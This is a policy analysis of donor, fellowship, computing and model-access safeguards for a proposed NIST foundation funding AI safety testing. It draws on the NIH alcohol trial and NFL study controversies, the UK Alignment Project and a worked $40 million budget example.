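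Recruiting people at high risk is a normal way to make a heart trial affordable, because more of them have heart attacks and strokes during the trial. It does much less to show whether alcohol causes cancer, which is rarer than heart disease in such a group and can take longer to appear. To use invented but plausible numbers, a trial that followed 3,900 people in each group for six years would have 23,400 person-years of observation per group. If 20 in every 1,000 abstainers had a heart attack or stroke each year and a daily drink cut that rate by a fifth, the researchers would expect 468 cases among the abstainers and 374 among the drinkers. That gap of 94 is more than three times the difference that chance would typically produce, about 29.

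Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 abstainers developed a particular cancer each year and that a daily drink raised the rate by a tenth. The expected number of cases would be 70 among the abstainers and 77 among the drinkers. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12, so the researchers could easily miss the harm or even find fewer cancers among the drinkers. Reporting that the trial found "no significant increase in cancer" would then be accurate but misleading.

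Outside reviewers whom NIH consulted in 2018 concluded that the alcohol trial could show benefits while missing harms. They found that it had too few patients and too short a follow-up to assess cancer properly. Its main outcome, which combined several kinds of event into one count, also left out heart failure, so those cases would not have counted against alcohol.

It is harder to say how much of this the companies caused. Mitchell and colleagues argue that officials, researchers and executives "coproduced" a biased design. They quote executives suggesting changes, but do not show that any suggestion reached the final protocol. The lead investigator, Kenneth Mukamal, needed no persuading, since he and a colleague had already concluded in a 2001 review that alcohol was the main reason moderate drinkers had less heart disease. The researchers stand by the integrity of their decisions.

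The simplest explanation is that officials and researchers who already expected a benefit offered the companies a trial likely to find one, and the companies agreed to pay for it. The need for money could influence the design without any executive demanding a change. A rule against donors altering a study would not catch this, because the design would suit the donor from the beginning. An independent review before anyone looked for donors would have had a better chance. Two scientists recruited by NIH in 2018 concluded from the methods alone, without relying on the e-mails, that the study should not have gone forward as designed.

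The prospect of a large gift also gave company executives regular access to the people who decided which alcohol research the government would fund, a benefit that no gift agreement would mention. The industry's policy centre asked for and received a list of people attending a scientific symposium. A trade association complained to an institute official about an international report on alcohol policy, and another raised an institute-funded study of how privatising spirits sales affects drinking. An official wrote that the industry kept pressing the institute about the national dietary guidelines.

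### Why NIH stopped the trial

In March 2018 the New York Times published details of the institute's approaches to the industry, and NIH's director, Francis Collins, soon ordered a review. The trial enrolled 105 people between 5 February and 10 May, when it stopped enrolling, according to Healio (2018). Anheuser-Busch InBev stopped funding the trial on 9 June. On 15 June NIH's advisory committee voted unanimously to end the trial, and Collins agreed.

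He stopped the trial mainly because few people would have believed the results. He doubted that they could have enough credibility "to influence anybody's decision-making", and Koob called the trial "irrevocably damaged", according to MPR News (2018). Larry Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, agreed. Nobody had accused the researchers of falsifying data, and they had collected hardly any. A standards agency could sensibly judge its own work by whether people would believe it. A developer's customers need to believe a test as well as benefit from it, and they could stop believing NIST's tests even if every score were correct.

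By the time the trial stopped, it had used $11.8 million of the companies' money and $4 million of the institute's, or about $150,000 per participant, much of it presumably spent on setup. The dispute over moderate drinking remained unsettled. The *Milbank Quarterly* history warns against seeing the episode purely as companies trying to buy science, since the institute's scientists had good reasons to want a trial. That is a fair point about their motives, but the outside reviewers rejected the trial's design on scientific grounds.

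Participants in the trial would have had trouble learning who was paying for it. FNIH's website listed the five companies, but the public trial registry named only the alcohol institute as sponsor, as Bernard Lo and Deborah Grady noted in the medical journal JAMA. The title page of the trial's protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (2018), also lists the institute as the funder and omits the companies. Listing donors on a foundation's website is not enough, because people who read or join a study will look at the study's documents.

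### What NIH changed

Under reforms that NIH (2018) set out in December, institutes would discuss every funding call in an open session before publishing it. Outside scientists would no longer have a direct role in writing the calls, and institutes would post online the materials from any workshop that informed a call. NIH would make the final decisions on trial design and data analysis. It also planned to record centrally when an institute declined a partner for reasons such as reputation, so that the partner could not quietly try another institute.

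The changes that affect FNIH mostly concern how projects reach it. A joint NIH and FNIH steering committee reviews the projects, and NIH drafted a more specific description of what the committee should consider. NIH also added five questions to the form its staff submit. Staff have to state whether they have exchanged e-mails or calls with possible partners, met them, or discussed scientific goals, data or funding with them. They can answer each question "yes", "no" or "unsure", with space for a description.

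These questions address the omission in the alcohol proposal, but staff willing to hide a meeting could also falsely answer "no". The written answer would still help, because a false statement on a form is easier to punish than a failure to volunteer information. The bigger gap is that the questions cover only contacts by NIH staff. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the researchers in the alcohol case approached Diageo first, and that approach would not have to appear on the form if institute staff took no part in it.

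The form also includes a question for staff about which private funders might be interested in the project. This helps FNIH's fundraisers, but it gets institute staff thinking about who might pay while they are still planning the work.

The steering committee's draft scoring sheet has a similar weakness. It gives each project one point or none on ten criteria, such as fitting NIH's mission, having a clear budget and avoiding conflicts of interest, and adds up the points without setting a passing total. A project could therefore fail on conflicts of interest and still score nine out of ten. The institute can also earn the conflict point by proposing "adequate management" of the problem. A better sheet would treat a serious conflict as a reason to reject the project, whatever its other merits.

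To check that the rules were working, NIH said its institute directors would review their institutes' partnerships from the previous 24 months, looking for records of how staff had chosen each partner and proof that funding calls had gone through a public session. The reviews would find missing paperwork, but they rely on directors to report problems in their own institutes, and senior staff had been involved in the alcohol case.

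The alcohol institute's habits may not have been easy to change. Movendi International, a group that campaigns against alcohol harm, republished the conclusions of a study of the institute's relations with the industry. The study found that the institute's leaders had themselves kept those relations going, and had sometimes criticised public health researchers in their correspondence with companies. It didn't test the new form, so it can't show whether the form works.

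To test the forms properly, an inspector general could use random rechecks, as in the Gujarat experiment. Each year the inspector could choose a few funded projects at random, search the relevant staff's e-mails and calendars for the companies involved, and compare the results with the forms. If the searches found 50 contacts and staff had declared only 40, the forms would have missed a fifth of them. The searches would also give staff a reason to fill in the forms honestly, since they would not know in advance which projects the inspector would choose.

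### Five clauses for a gift agreement

The two cases suggest what a NIST foundation should require from donors before accepting their money. The table lists these terms and the failure each one addresses.

| Clause | What the donor agrees to | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | The foundation or a neutral account holds the full cost of the project before NIST invites applications | The league still held most of its gift when it objected to the Boston team |
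| No contact with applicants or reviewers | The donor, its advisers and its trade associations do not discuss the project with anyone who may apply for it, review it or award it | League physicians took their objections to NIH, and drinks companies discussed the trial's design with its future leaders |
| No veto | The donor chooses a broad subject, and NIST chooses the project, the team and the method | The league could decline to pay for a project it disliked |
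| No refund over results | The donor can't recover the money because of a finding or a researcher, and NIST can move what remains to other work on the same subject | More than half of the league's pledge went unused, and cancelling the alcohol trial left $55.9 million of the companies' pledges unspent |
| Reporting of contacts | The donor lists its contacts about the project with agency staff and likely applicants, including those before the gift, and the foundation publishes the list | FNIH did not know about the talks between the industry and the alcohol institute |

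Payment in advance is the most useful protection for an agency with little money. If the NFL had paid for the whole study before NIH chose a team, it would have had nothing to withhold from that team, and NIH would not have had to find $16 million elsewhere. Some donors will refuse to pay for seven years of research at once, and the foundation can offer them a smaller project or a neutral account that pays out on fixed dates. The account's manager should release each payment when the researchers have done the agreed work, without asking whether the donor is pleased with it.

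The ban on contact needs more care in AI testing than in medicine, because developers' engineers regularly talk to government testers, who can't examine an unreleased model without their help. The ban should cover only the project that the gift pays for. A donor's engineer who finds an error in a proposed test should be able to write to the foundation, which would publish the comment for every applicant to see. She should not be able to call a university team that is bidding to build the test. Limiting donors to published comments may prevent some useful conversations, but it would let competitors point out when a technical correction also makes the test easier.

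A contract can give a donor a veto without using the word. If a developer promises $10 million for AI safety but has to approve each project's budget, it can reject a test for deception by questioning the cost. The agreement should say that the donor has no right of approval after signing. The gift's subject also has to be broad enough to leave NIST a choice of tests, such as "testing whether models can break into computer networks" rather than one named benchmark.

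The refund clause has to cover fraud and projects that never start, with an independent arbitrator deciding whether either has occurred. The clause's rule on leftover money matters just as much. When NIH ended the alcohol trial, it gave up the rest of the companies' pledges, which a wealthy agency could bear. A smaller one might keep a flawed project going to avoid losing the funds. NIST would have less reason to do so if it could move the money to better work on the same subject. But it might then be tempted to cancel a sound project to spend the money on something it preferred, so the foundation should first require a vote by outside advisers, like the one that preceded NIH's decision.

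In the alcohol case, the first four clauses would have come too late, because the companies had commented on the design before anyone signed the gift agreement. But the agreement could have required the companies to list any such conversations from the previous three years and to confirm that the list was complete. FNIH would then have learned from the donors about the meetings that the institute's staff had hidden, and could have compared the donors' list with the staff's own form. A company might lie, but it would be relying on several officials, researchers and trade associations to keep quiet, with its money and reputation at risk. A donor that omits a conversation should lose any right to influence the use of the money and be barred from giving again for some years.

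The agreement still wouldn't bind agency staff, who don't sign it. NIST would need its own rule barring anyone who plans, reviews or awards a project from approaching a company about paying for it, with penalties that the inspector general can recommend. Staff should give the foundation a list of needs and leave the choice of donors to its fundraisers. The outside reviewers should approve the project's design before the fundraisers contact any donors, because after that both NIST and the foundation will have a reason to want the project to go ahead.

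Someone also has to enforce the contract, and a foundation that hopes for another gift is unlikely to sue a donor. State attorneys general usually have the power to protect charitable gifts, but they may not notice a breach in a technical project. The foundation's charter could entitle the Commerce Department's inspector general to receive a copy of every agreement and to demand payment under it. Automatic penalties would be simpler. If a donor missed a payment, for example, a public notice would name it within a week, and the foundation would have to refuse its gifts until it paid.

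## Accepting privately paid staff, computing power and model access

Payment in advance protects a foundation against a donor that changes its mind, but only if the gift is money. NIST's AI testers also need specialists, computing power and models to test, and a company that lends any of these can withdraw them partway through a project. Money can't always buy a replacement, because only the developer of a closed model can provide access to it.

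### How a nonprofit can pay people who work inside an agency

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. They work at the agency but remain employed by their own organisation, and the two employers negotiate how to split the cost. The agency may pay all, some or none of it, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Such a nonprofit can therefore pay the whole salary of someone who works in a federal office.

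Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), a nonprofit can lend staff to a federal agency only if one of its main functions is offering research, advice or similar services to governments or universities. The agency that wants the staff decides whether the nonprofit qualifies. Each person must have held a career job at the nonprofit for at least 90 days. An assignment can last up to two years, with an extension of up to two more.

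IFP argues that fellows whom a NIST foundation placed under the Act would be more accountable than other privately funded ones, because Congress would set the foundation's mission and NIST's leaders would be nonvoting members of its board. That is an advantage over a scheme run by a think tank, but the foundation's donors would still pay the salaries. Under the Act's rules, the foundation would have to employ each recruit for three months before she could start at NIST, which would slow a process that IFP wants to be fast. Her assignment would also end automatically if she left the foundation's payroll. A donor that stopped funding a fellowship could therefore remove a tester in the middle of her work, unless the foundation had collected her full salary at the start.

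Under federal conflict-of-interest law, borrowed staff may not take part in a matter in which they, their close family or their own organisation has a financial interest. They also may not take outside pay for government work, which presumably means pay from anyone except their usual employer. A developer could not top up a fellow's salary directly, but it could give the foundation the money to pay her more. OPM's list of these rules mentions the fellow's organisation but not its donors. If Google paid for two fellowships, the fellows would have to avoid decisions about the foundation's finances, but the financial-interest rule would not clearly keep them from testing Google's next model.

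The government doesn't know how many people work under these arrangements. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) found that OPM lacked complete and accurate records, and OPM rejected GAO's recommendation to collect them. The four departments and agencies that GAO examined used the programme sparingly, mostly to bring in scientists for difficult technical projects, and checked candidates for conflicts of interest. Inspectors general found weaker controls at other agencies. In 2017 the National Science Foundation needed better conflict-of-interest controls for borrowed staff, and in 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency could not say how many borrowed staff it had.

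### The White House adviser and the RAND award

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such assignment, using records the newspaper obtained under freedom-of-information law. Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While he held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, he brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help write AI policy. The records show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the government reimbursed the university every month. So taxpayers paid for his work, which they would not do under the fellowships that IFP proposes.

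The allegation of a conflict rests on a longer chain of connections. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits, but the administration later rescinded them. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" through fellows of this kind.

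Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often back people who already agree with them, a difficulty that also arises with company-funded research. Its account doesn't show that Moskovitz or Anthropic asked Buchanan for anything, and there is a national security case for chip controls that is independent of Anthropic's profits. This evidence falls far short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture.

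The connections still matter for rule-writing, because Buchanan was on leave from a university whose policy centre depended on one donor. A recusal rule based only on who paid him during the assignment would not have covered that connection. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally when Anthropic prospers, but a charity that holds the shares then has more money to give away.

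Matheny now runs RAND, which was central to an earlier dispute over NIST grants. On 14 December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants planned for its new AI Safety Institute. They criticised the agency for a lack of transparency and not announcing a competition, and complained that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy". *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identifies RAND as NIST's intended partner and describes it as tied to technology billionaires and the AI industry. RAND had also advised on the presidential order that gave NIST the work, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

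A NIST spokeswoman said the agency had received the letter and would respond, according to a news report that AIPressRoom reposted. Five days after the letter, NIST publicly asked outside experts and companies how it should evaluate AI models, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted the request.

The legislators had a fair complaint about procedure. An organisation that helps to write an order should not then receive money to carry it out without a competition, even if it is the best candidate. But their letter was about a planned award, and no work under it could yet have affected a NIST test, so the letter is not evidence that RAND's donors influenced one. An open competition would have answered the complaint but caused some delay, at a time when NIST had few other places to find people who understood the models.

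### Recusal and cooling-off periods for fellows

The U.S. House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan would fill part of the gap in the records. Before a temporary fellow did AI work for an agency, both the fellow and the agency's head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform an "inherently governmental function", meaning work that only government officials should do. The agency's inspector general would report every year on how many fellows the agency used, what they did and who paid them. Under such a rule, fellows could build and run tests, which others can recheck, while permanent staff set the pass marks.

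The draft covers only people who are not federal employees, so an agency could escape the rule by formally appointing borrowed staff instead of taking them on loan. Under OPM's guidance, appointed staff count as federal employees for the length of the assignment. The agencies GAO examined, however, used only loans. The yearly audit would also list whoever pays the fellow, which would probably be the foundation rather than the developer funding it.

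A NIST foundation should publish the original source of each fellow's salary and bar the fellow from working on that donor's models. It should also bar the fellow from working on models made by the donor's rivals, since the donor gains if those models fail. When there are few developers, these rules sharply reduce the number of fellows who can work on a test. Suppose three developers each pay for four fellows. If the fellows avoid only their own sponsor's models, eight of the twelve can work on any one test. If they also avoid rivals' models, none can. In practice, following both rules means taking fellowship money only from donors without a stake in AI companies, and such donors may pay for fewer fellows.

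Recusal also has to cover a fellow's former employers. The engineers who know most about frontier models have often worked for a developer and may own its shares, which are hard to sell if the company is private. NIST could not assign such an engineer to her former employer's models, even if nobody else at NIST understood them better.

Fellows' next jobs are a harder problem. Assignments last at most four years without a break, and OPM tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent posts, so every fellow knows she will soon leave. A cooling-off period would bar her, for a year after leaving NIST, from working for any company whose models she had tested. A ban covering every leading developer would protect the tests better, but it would drive away many of the people the fellowship is meant to attract.

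The foundation could make the ban easier to accept by paying fellows during it. OPM says the agreement should let a borrowed employee return to her old job or a comparable one, so a fellow could spend the year working for the foundation, perhaps on tests at universities. If it paid her $300,000 a year at NIST and half that during the ban, two years of her work would cost $750,000 instead of $600,000. The extra $150,000 is a modest price for a tester who does not need to impress the companies she is testing, although some engineers would still refuse to spend a year away from the most advanced models.

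### The Alignment Project's funders

Britain has already mixed government, company and philanthropic money in one AI safety fund. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new contributions raised the total to £27 million in February 2026.

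The table lists the AI and cloud companies that contributed. The figures come from two UK government announcements, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* and *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and from OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The government named Anthropic as a backer without describing its gift, but Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that it was computing power.

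| Company | Joined | Contribution | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing power | None given |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Grant of $7.5 million | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Funding | None given |

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million. If Amazon gave the full amount and its credits count towards the total, the two companies account for 39 percent. Contributions from Anthropic and Microsoft raise the industry share further, but readers can't work out by how much. The other backers include government research bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

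The first round drew more than 800 applications. Institute staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their proposals, and 60 won grants after review by experts and a moderation board, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promised a final assessment by a panel independent of the staff who had helped the applicants, but it also let each funder, including the companies, score applications "according to their own criteria". The institute's account of the results doesn't mention any scores from funders, so it is unclear whether a company used this right.

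OpenAI wrote that its money did not influence the selection process, and the timing supports this. It joined after reviewers had vetted the proposals, so its grant paid for more projects from an existing pool. A NIST foundation could require this order by having outside experts rank the proposals first, then asking donors to pay for as many as possible from the top of the list. Donors could not suggest a better project once the ranking began, and a developer's engineers may well know of one, but they could suggest it publicly beforehand.

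Control over results was weaker. Funders other than the institute could set their own grant terms. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advises applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. That advice may be meant mainly for start-ups that took venture capital through the scheme, but it would also let a company delay publication of a study of its own model.

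The fund has a board of experts whose stated role is to guide its research, and some of them had ties that the official descriptions left out or did not discuss. The government's announcements introduce Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but Transformer points out that he also sits on OpenAI's board. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the fund's 60 grants. Nothing suggests that any adviser voted on a grant, and Bengio's group might well have won on merit. The institute could have removed the doubt by publishing the advisers' affiliations in full and stating who withdrew from which decision.

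### Computing credits without conditions

Donated computing helps researchers who could not otherwise afford large experiments. It costs the donor less than its face value suggests, because a cloud company prices the credits at what it would have charged. It can also affect the work in ways that a cheque does not. Credits work only on the donor's machines, so a team writes its software for them and has a reason to keep using them afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page also offers credits for using companies' models over the internet. A researcher who tests a model with these credits sends her questions through the developer's servers, and the developer could study them before she publishes unless the agreement forbids it.

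A foundation should accept computing credits only if it can decide who uses them and can use them for any test, including tests of the donor's and its competitors' models. The donor should have no right to see the work, approve publication or cancel the credits over a result. The Alignment Project let applicants request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, and a foundation could require this for its most sensitive tests. These conditions would deprive the foundation of some expertise, since large experiments often fail for reasons that only the provider's engineers can diagnose. The foundation would have to let those engineers repair the machines without giving them access to the test questions.

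The U.S. House of Representatives draft would create a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a shared supply of computing, data and tools for researchers, under the National Science Foundation. Its purposes would include helping people test and benchmark AI systems. One sentence would authorise it to accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property" from companies. The word "services" clearly covers computing time and engineers' labour, whereas it is unclear whether the EPIC Act does.

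The clause on donations doesn't limit the conditions a donor can attach or the share one company can give. The resource would have to publish only the categories of its sources, not the companies' names or the amounts. Its advisory committees would include private-sector members and would be exempt from the law on open meetings. A developer could give most of the machines that researchers use to test its models, and the public might learn from the report only that the resource had received computing from "cloud providers". The draft does include two useful protections. The resource could not rely on a single cloud provider for its cloud services, and it would have to reserve a significant share of computing for projects on safety, security or other topics in the public interest. Congress could keep both protections and also require the resource to publish the donor, value and conditions of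 every gift.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the US testing centre's first voluntary agreements in 2024. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would receive major new models before and after release, work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part.

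Early access gives the developer a skilled outside check and lets the government learn about dangerous abilities before the public can use them. But a closed model has only one supplier, so the centre cannot look for another as a foundation can when it loses a donor. Without cancelling its agreement or making a threat, a developer unhappy with a report could give the centre three days with its next model instead of three weeks, or blame a busy release schedule for sending a version that refuses the most revealing questions. The centre could not prove that this was a punishment, and its staff would have a reason to word the next report more gently. NIST's announcements give no sign that any developer has done this, but the risk comes from the terms of the arrangement and would exist even if every company had behaved well.

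Open models don't carry this risk because the centre can test them without permission, so it can criticise their developers more freely than it can criticise the American companies whose closed models it wants to test again. A reader comparing its reports might mistake the resulting difference in criticism for a difference in safety.

Britain depends on the same goodwill. Its institute advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits. But City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that its tests had been limited by a lack of direct access to training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Early access to a model is valuable, but without the weights and training data, testers cannot check everything the developer can.

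The direct remedy is a law that requires developers to provide access. The Obernolte and Trahan draft gives the centre a duty to assess AI systems, but that duty relies on "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and the reports of licensed private auditors. Congress could instead require every large frontier developer, as defined in the draft, to supply each new model a fixed number of days before release. The developer would also have to supply a version with reduced safeguards and give the government's testers the same tools its own testers use.

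A law can force a company to hand over a model but can't make its engineers helpful. They now have a reason to explain how to get the best performance out of a new model, whereas under compulsion they might answer only through lawyers. Testers who can't bring out a model's full abilities will judge it safer than it is. The government would then need more experts of its own, which would worsen the shortage of specialists and make the foundation's fellowships more tempting. Officials might also use the power to hold up releases by a company they disliked, so the law should let a release go ahead when the testing period ends unless the government justifies a delay in court.

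Until Congress acts, the centre could ask developers to sign agreements lasting several years and to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. It could also publish a log of when it received each model, in what form, and how long it had to test it before release. Once a model was on sale, the log would reveal nothing secret about it, but outsiders could see whether access shrank after an unfavourable report. Some developers might refuse to sign, and the centre would then have to choose between testing their models without these terms and not testing them.

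## A worked example: testing a $40 million foundation against past failures

This example applies the proposed rules for a NIST foundation to an invented foundation with an invented budget. The foundation supports an AI standards body, has the charter that the EPIC Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give a NIST foundation, and has added no safeguards of its own. Three AI developers each give it $12 million a year, and philanthropies together give $4 million, so 90 percent of its $40 million income comes from companies whose models the standards body will judge. The foundation spends all of its income, with $6 million going to writing standards, $24 million to shared test equipment and computing, and $10 million to evaluations.

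### Where the budget is weak

Each developer gives $12 million of the foundation's $40 million income, or 30 percent. If one left, the foundation could not cut all its spending equally, because it would already have signed contracts for much of its equipment and computing. Evaluations are easier to cancel, but they cost only $10 million, so cancelling all of them would still leave the foundation $2 million short. A developer's departure could therefore end the testing even if the developer never asked for that.

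A reserve could cover the loss while the board looked for another donor or asked Congress for money. Covering eighteen months would take $12 million × 1.5, or $18 million. The EPIC Act requires no reserve, and a foundation that saved 5 percent of its income would need nine years to save that much. Developers that dislike a strict test may also leave together. The same $18 million would last nine months if two left and six months if all three did.

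Nguyen and colleagues would let only non-industry money pay for specifications. These cost $6 million, and the philanthropies give only $4 million. The developers give $36 million towards equipment and evaluations that cost $34 million, but the $2 million left over can't go to specifications under this rule. NIST could transfer up to $1.25 million a year under the EPIC Act, which could reduce the gap to $750,000. The philanthropies could close the full $2 million gap by giving 50 percent more. The board might be tempted to charge the standards writers' rent and management to the developers instead, but the specifications would then still depend on industry money, even though the accounts showed otherwise.

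Tax law creates another difficulty. Most charities want to be public charities, because the law taxes a private foundation's investment income and bars it from most dealings with its large donors, such as buying computing from them. Under IRS instructions for 2025 returns, a charity normally qualifies if at least a third of its support over five years comes from government, the general public and other public charities. Any other donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of the total, which here is $4 million of $200 million. Each of the three developers gives $60 million, of which $4 million counts. The philanthropies' $20 million counts as $4 million if it all comes from one private donor, and in full if five donors share it equally. The foundation's qualifying support is therefore between $16 million and $32 million, or 8 to 16 percent, which is below the one-third threshold.

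A charity with at least 10 percent public support can still qualify if other facts show that the public supports it, so this foundation might pass or fail. The test would first apply in its sixth year. The foundation could also qualify as a "supporting organisation", but in the simplest version NIST's officials would regularly appoint most of its board. That would give the Commerce Department lasting control over appointments, whereas the EPIC Act ends that control after the first board.

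### A donor objects to the chosen grantee

In its first spring, the foundation asks outside reviewers to choose a university team for a $3 million study of whether chatbots deceive customers. They choose a team whose leader has criticised one of the developers. That developer calls the foundation's executive director to question the team leader's fairness, much as the football league did with NIH.

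The EPIC Act's limits on donors' conditions would almost certainly bar a gift agreement that excluded this team, but they would not cover the telephone call. The director has to weigh a $3 million grant against $12 million a year. NIH could afford to fund the Boston study itself, but this foundation has no spare money.

An outsider would probably see only a delay, or a second competition with slightly different terms, and either can have an innocent cause. If the foundation published the reviewers' ranking with each award, anyone could see that it had passed over the top team. The bill requires the foundation to tell Congress, in its first strategic plan, how it will be open about selecting and reviewing grants, so legislators could ask for the ranking then.

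### Agency staff design a project to please a donor

The alcohol trial showed that staff can shape a project around its likely funders before a foundation hears of it. The EPIC Act places no duty on NIST's staff that would prevent this, so suppose that NIST has copied NIH's 2018 rules for drafting funding calls more openly. Under those rules, NIST publishes at least the list of participants, the slides and a summary of each workshop, either within six weeks of the workshop or 30 days before the call.

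These rules would stop an official from quietly drafting a call with the scientist who later wins it. They would not stop an official who has spoken to nobody but knows where 90 percent of the foundation's money comes from. Suppose she plans a test of whether models can break into computer networks, and allows each model ten attempts at each task. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts, the chance that ten attempts will reveal the ability at all is

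1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent.

With 150 attempts, the chance is 95 percent. She may have chosen ten only because it is much cheaper, and if she had another reason, no e-mail would show it.

Outsiders could still judge the design without knowing her motive, as long as the call stated the number of attempts. They could also compare the workshop's participant list with the donors and the eventual winner.

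### A donor-paid fellow tests the donor's model

One of the developers funds a fellowship through the foundation, and NIST assigns the fellow to that developer's next model. The Office of Government Ethics' federal impartiality rule, *Personal and business relationships* (2025), covers borrowed staff as well as permanent ones. Under the rule, employees should stay out of a matter if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality because they have a "covered relationship" with one of the parties. These include financial relationships and any job the employee left within the past year.

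An engineer who had left the developer six months earlier would normally have to step aside, but the fellow in this example has never worked there. The foundation employs her, so it is unclear whether she has a covered relationship with the company that funds her salary. The rule also covers other circumstances that might raise doubts, such as an official testing a jet engine when her lifelong best friend heads aviation at the company that makes it. However, it mostly relies on employees to raise such circumstances themselves.

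The rule also covers only matters that involve specific parties, such as testing one company's model. Drafting a standard for the whole industry generally does not count, so the fellow could help set the pass mark for every model, including her sponsor's, without triggering the rule.

Where the rule applies, an ethics official may still let the employee take part if the government's need for her outweighs doubts about her impartiality. One factor is how hard it would be to reassign the work, which will usually favour letting her continue where few people can test advanced models. Once allowed to take part, she may not withdraw because of those doubts. The official has to record the decision in writing only if she asks, and most employees who step aside do not have to file anything. Outsiders could not see a possible conflict unless the foundation published who paid for each fellow and NIST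 published which models each fellow tested.

### A donor quits before an unfavourable result

In February a developer learns that a report due in April will show that its model helps with attacks its safeguards should block. It tells the foundation that money is tight and makes no further payments. The EPIC Act does not require donors to give notice.

With an $18 million reserve, the foundation could finish the report and replace the lost income until August of the following year. But the reserve could not buy access to the developer's next model. If one multiyear agreement covered both money and access, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, leaving early would be a breach of contract. The company could still decline to renew when the term ended, so the foundation's staff would have a reason to write gentler reports in the final year. If the agreements ended in different years, the staff would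 at least not face all the renewals at once.

The annual report might not reveal the departure for more than a year. A public register of planned tests would reveal a problem sooner, because outsiders could see in May that the April report was overdue. Without a register, they might never learn that the foundation had planned the test.

### Donors pay only for the risks that suit them

Suppose that NIST lists eight tests it needs, each costing $1.25 million. The developers offer to pay for five, on subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, but nobody offers to pay for the other three, on privacy, deception of customers and effects on jobs. The developers have broken no rule, because the rules limit what donors may demand but do not require them to fund any test.

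The three neglected tests would cost $3.75 million. The foundation's original budget has no free money for them, since the philanthropies' $4 million already goes to specifications. Nguyen and colleagues expect people to distrust a body that ignores their concerns, such as jobs and privacy. They would reserve seats for public-interest organisations and protect some funding for assessments of people's rights. Philanthropies have their own preferences too, so a protected fund does little good if its donors choose the subjects.

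Outsiders can spot this failure more easily than the other four, but only if NIST publishes its list of needs before the fundraisers approach anyone. They could then compare eight needs with five funded tests. If the foundation publishes only what it funds, they have to work out for themselves which subjects are missing.

### The revised design

The revised foundation would do the same work for the same $40 million, but six companies, the number that signed the White House accord, would each give $5 million, and the federal government would add $6 million. Each company would also make a one-time payment of $2.5 million into a reserve.

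| | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' yearly gifts | 3 × $12 million = $36 million | 6 × $5 million = $30 million |
| Philanthropies | $4 million | $4 million |
| Federal money | None | $6 million |
| Largest company's share of income | 30 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Specifications ($6 million) | $2 million short of non-industry money | All non-industry money |
| Equipment and computing ($24 million) | All company money | All company money |
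| Evaluations ($10 million) | All company money | $6 million from companies, $4 million from others |
| Reserve | None; $18 million needed to cover one departure for 18 months | $15 million, which covers two departures for 18 months |
| Public support under the tax test | 8 to 16 percent | 28 to 35 percent |

The $4 million for evaluations would pay for all three neglected tests, with $250,000 left over. The foundation would take these tests from NIST's list after public comment. The companies' money would go into a pooled fund, so no single company would sponsor a fellow. Fellows would still depend on the industry as a whole, so they would be allowed to run tests but not to set pass marks. The foundation would also publish its reviewers' rankings and a register of tests, and each gift agreement would cover model access as well as money.

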